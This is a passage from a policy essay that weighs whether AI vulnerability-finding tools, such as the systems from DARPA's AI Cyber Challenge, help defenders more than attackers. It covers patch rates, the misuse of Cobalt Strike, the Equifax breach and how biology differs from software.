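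The $359,000 works out to about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws, real and planted, that DARPA counted as patched. That is still reasonable compared with the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The figure excludes the prizes, which DARPA put at more than $29 million, and the teams' two years of work. Those were the costs of inventing the systems, and the public would not have to pay them again each time someone used one.

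### From the contest to real software

The teams had agreed in advance to publish their systems as open-source software. Four did so on the day of the results, and DARPA said the others would follow within weeks. The published systems were still not easy to use, because they ran on clusters of rented computers with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, while a volunteer maintainer may have one laptop. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend lighter versions and describe a follow-up project that gives the systems a common way to work with ordinary open-source software.

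DARPA and ARPA-H then set aside another $1.4 million to reward teams for finding and fixing flaws in important real-world software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. The teams received $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw.

Two teams have published figures on how many of their findings in later work led to a repair. According to FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team found 62 flaws across 26 projects after the contest. Woeste gives the figures for Team Atlanta.

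| Flaws | Found | Patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, in the final | 54 | 43 | 80% |
| Real, in the final | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| FuzzingBrain's later work | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Team Atlanta's later work | 25 | 9 | 36% |

In the top two rows, "patched" means a system wrote a patch. In the bottom two, it means the project's maintainers had fixed the flaw, which is a stricter standard. Some of the recent reports will lead to repairs later, and Team Atlanta had eight more on the way.

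Even so, these two teams did much better than Anthropic, whose reports to open-source maintainers had led to a patch in about one case in eight. The two teams reported far fewer flaws, which probably made it easier for maintainers to keep up. Contest teams also sent maintainers a suggested patch in several cases. Outside the contest, all these patch rates are below 80 per cent, so whether they are high enough depends on what attackers could have found anyway.

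Infrastructure companies have been slower to take part. Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, in a partnership with the US health department. It had to build a new system because the devices' software is usually available only as machine code, which is harder for AI models to read.

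Many infrastructure suppliers use the open-source software that the teams repaired, so they benefit without signing anything. But they still have to put the repaired version into their products, and their customers then have to install the update.

### Whether attackers use defenders' tools

Criminals have often misused tools built to test defences. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program, lets a security team imitate an intruder in its own organisation's network. Ransomware groups spread illegal copies, and in 2023 Microsoft linked these to more than 68 attacks on health-care organisations in over 19 countries. Microsoft, the program's owner Fortra and a health-sector group obtained an American court order against the computers running such copies. In 2024 police in several countries had 593 more internet addresses taken offline. Fortra later said the number of unauthorised copies in use had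 fallen by 80 per cent in two years.

The case supports the critics' warning, but it also shows that a tool's owner can limit misuse after it has begun. Fortra could go to court because the copies were illegal. Anyone may use an open-source tool, so its makers have no such remedy, and they cannot recall it.

Misusing security tools used to require some skill, but Murphy and Stone expect AI to coach beginners in using Metasploit, a widely available program for testing whether known flaws can be exploited. If they are right, tools that have been public for years will become more dangerous without any new research.

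It is harder to judge whether the AI Cyber Challenge helped attackers much. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt the published systems to write exploits. They kept the details of real flaws out of their paper, and the organisers keep each flaw confidential until there is a fix or 90 days have passed. They also argue that the systems favour defence because they repair flaws as well as find them, but an attacker could use the systems to find flaws and ignore the repairs.

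The better defence of DARPA's decision is that attackers would soon have had something similar. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, dates the first discovery of an unknown flaw by an AI model to 2024. Through most of 2025, such discoveries were reported in ones or tens. Then Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. DARPA's teams had published their systems only about six months earlier. Commercial models have safeguards that published systems lack, but open-weight models were not far behind the commercial ones.

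So q₀ was rising quickly, whatever DARPA did. Publication may have helped some attackers for a few months, while the repairs are permanent.

### Who can repair in time

Murphy and Stone think the usual question of whether AI favours attack or defence leaves out most organisations. A company such as Google can search its code with AI and patch a flaw before release. What they call "trailing-edge organizations" run old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. These organisations barely use AI for defence, so they do not benefit when attackers and defenders both get more of it.

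This seems to be common. In British government figures they cite, only 32 per cent of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Some firms may update promptly without a policy, or have one and not follow it.

The 2017 breach of Equifax, an American company that holds people's credit records, shows why a good patch may not be enough. In March, the maintainers of a free program that Equifax used announced a serious flaw. The US government alerted Equifax, whose staff thought they had finished patching within days but had missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax did not notice the breach until the end of July.

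Internal auditors had warned Equifax years before its 2017 breach to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its systems. Research on finding flaws would not have prevented the breach, because Equifax and the attackers already knew about the flaw, but a program that reliably found forgotten servers might have prevented it.

Murphy and Stone argue that most such organisations have escaped serious attacks so far because skilled attackers are scarce and choose profitable targets. They expect AI to make attacks cheap enough that small targets become profitable too. If they are right, unpatched flaws will cause more harm even if the number of flaws stays the same.

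*Tipping the Scales* raises another problem, the cost of running the best models. A defender has to check everything it owns, while an attacker can choose one part. In a hypothetical case where a thorough check costs $5,000 per program, a power company running 400 programs would have to pay $2 million, while an attacker could pay $5,000 to examine the program that looked weakest.

Sharing the work reduces this disadvantage. If 350 of those programs are standard products, their makers can check each one once for all their customers. The power company then has to check only the 50 it built for itself, at a cost of $250,000. Public money spent on widely used software therefore helps more companies than money spent on one company's systems, but it does not protect the custom programs, which are often the oldest.

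Another article in War on the Rocks advises policymakers to identify especially vulnerable targets instead of asking which side AI favours overall. This advice also makes sense for research funders, because the same flaw-finding tool could help a cloud company and harm a rural hospital.

### Why biology may differ

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* notes that a technology can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. The reasoning above depends on a feature of software that biology mostly lacks. Anyone can copy a correct patch at once and at almost no cost, and the patch closes the flaw on every computer that installs it.

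Vaccines take much longer to supply than software patches, and some vaccinated people still fall ill. If a research project revealed many new ways to cause disease, the share that defenders could counter might stay close to zero for years. By the break-even test, such a project would do harm unless attackers already knew nearly everything it revealed.

Attackers face physical obstacles in biology too. Murphy and Stone observe that someone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop but needs access to a laboratory to make a biological weapon. An attacker who learns about a weakness may therefore be unable to use it, so the test should count only the weaknesses that attackers can use. The need for a laboratory offers less protection against people who already work in one, such as the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters.

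The balance between these two differences is uncertain and probably varies by project. Even *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay sceptical of speeding up defensive technology in general, makes a partial exception for biotechnology. Some biological defences can also be updated quickly, like software. When researchers find that a program for screening DNA orders misses certain toxins, its makers can send every customer a corrected version within days.
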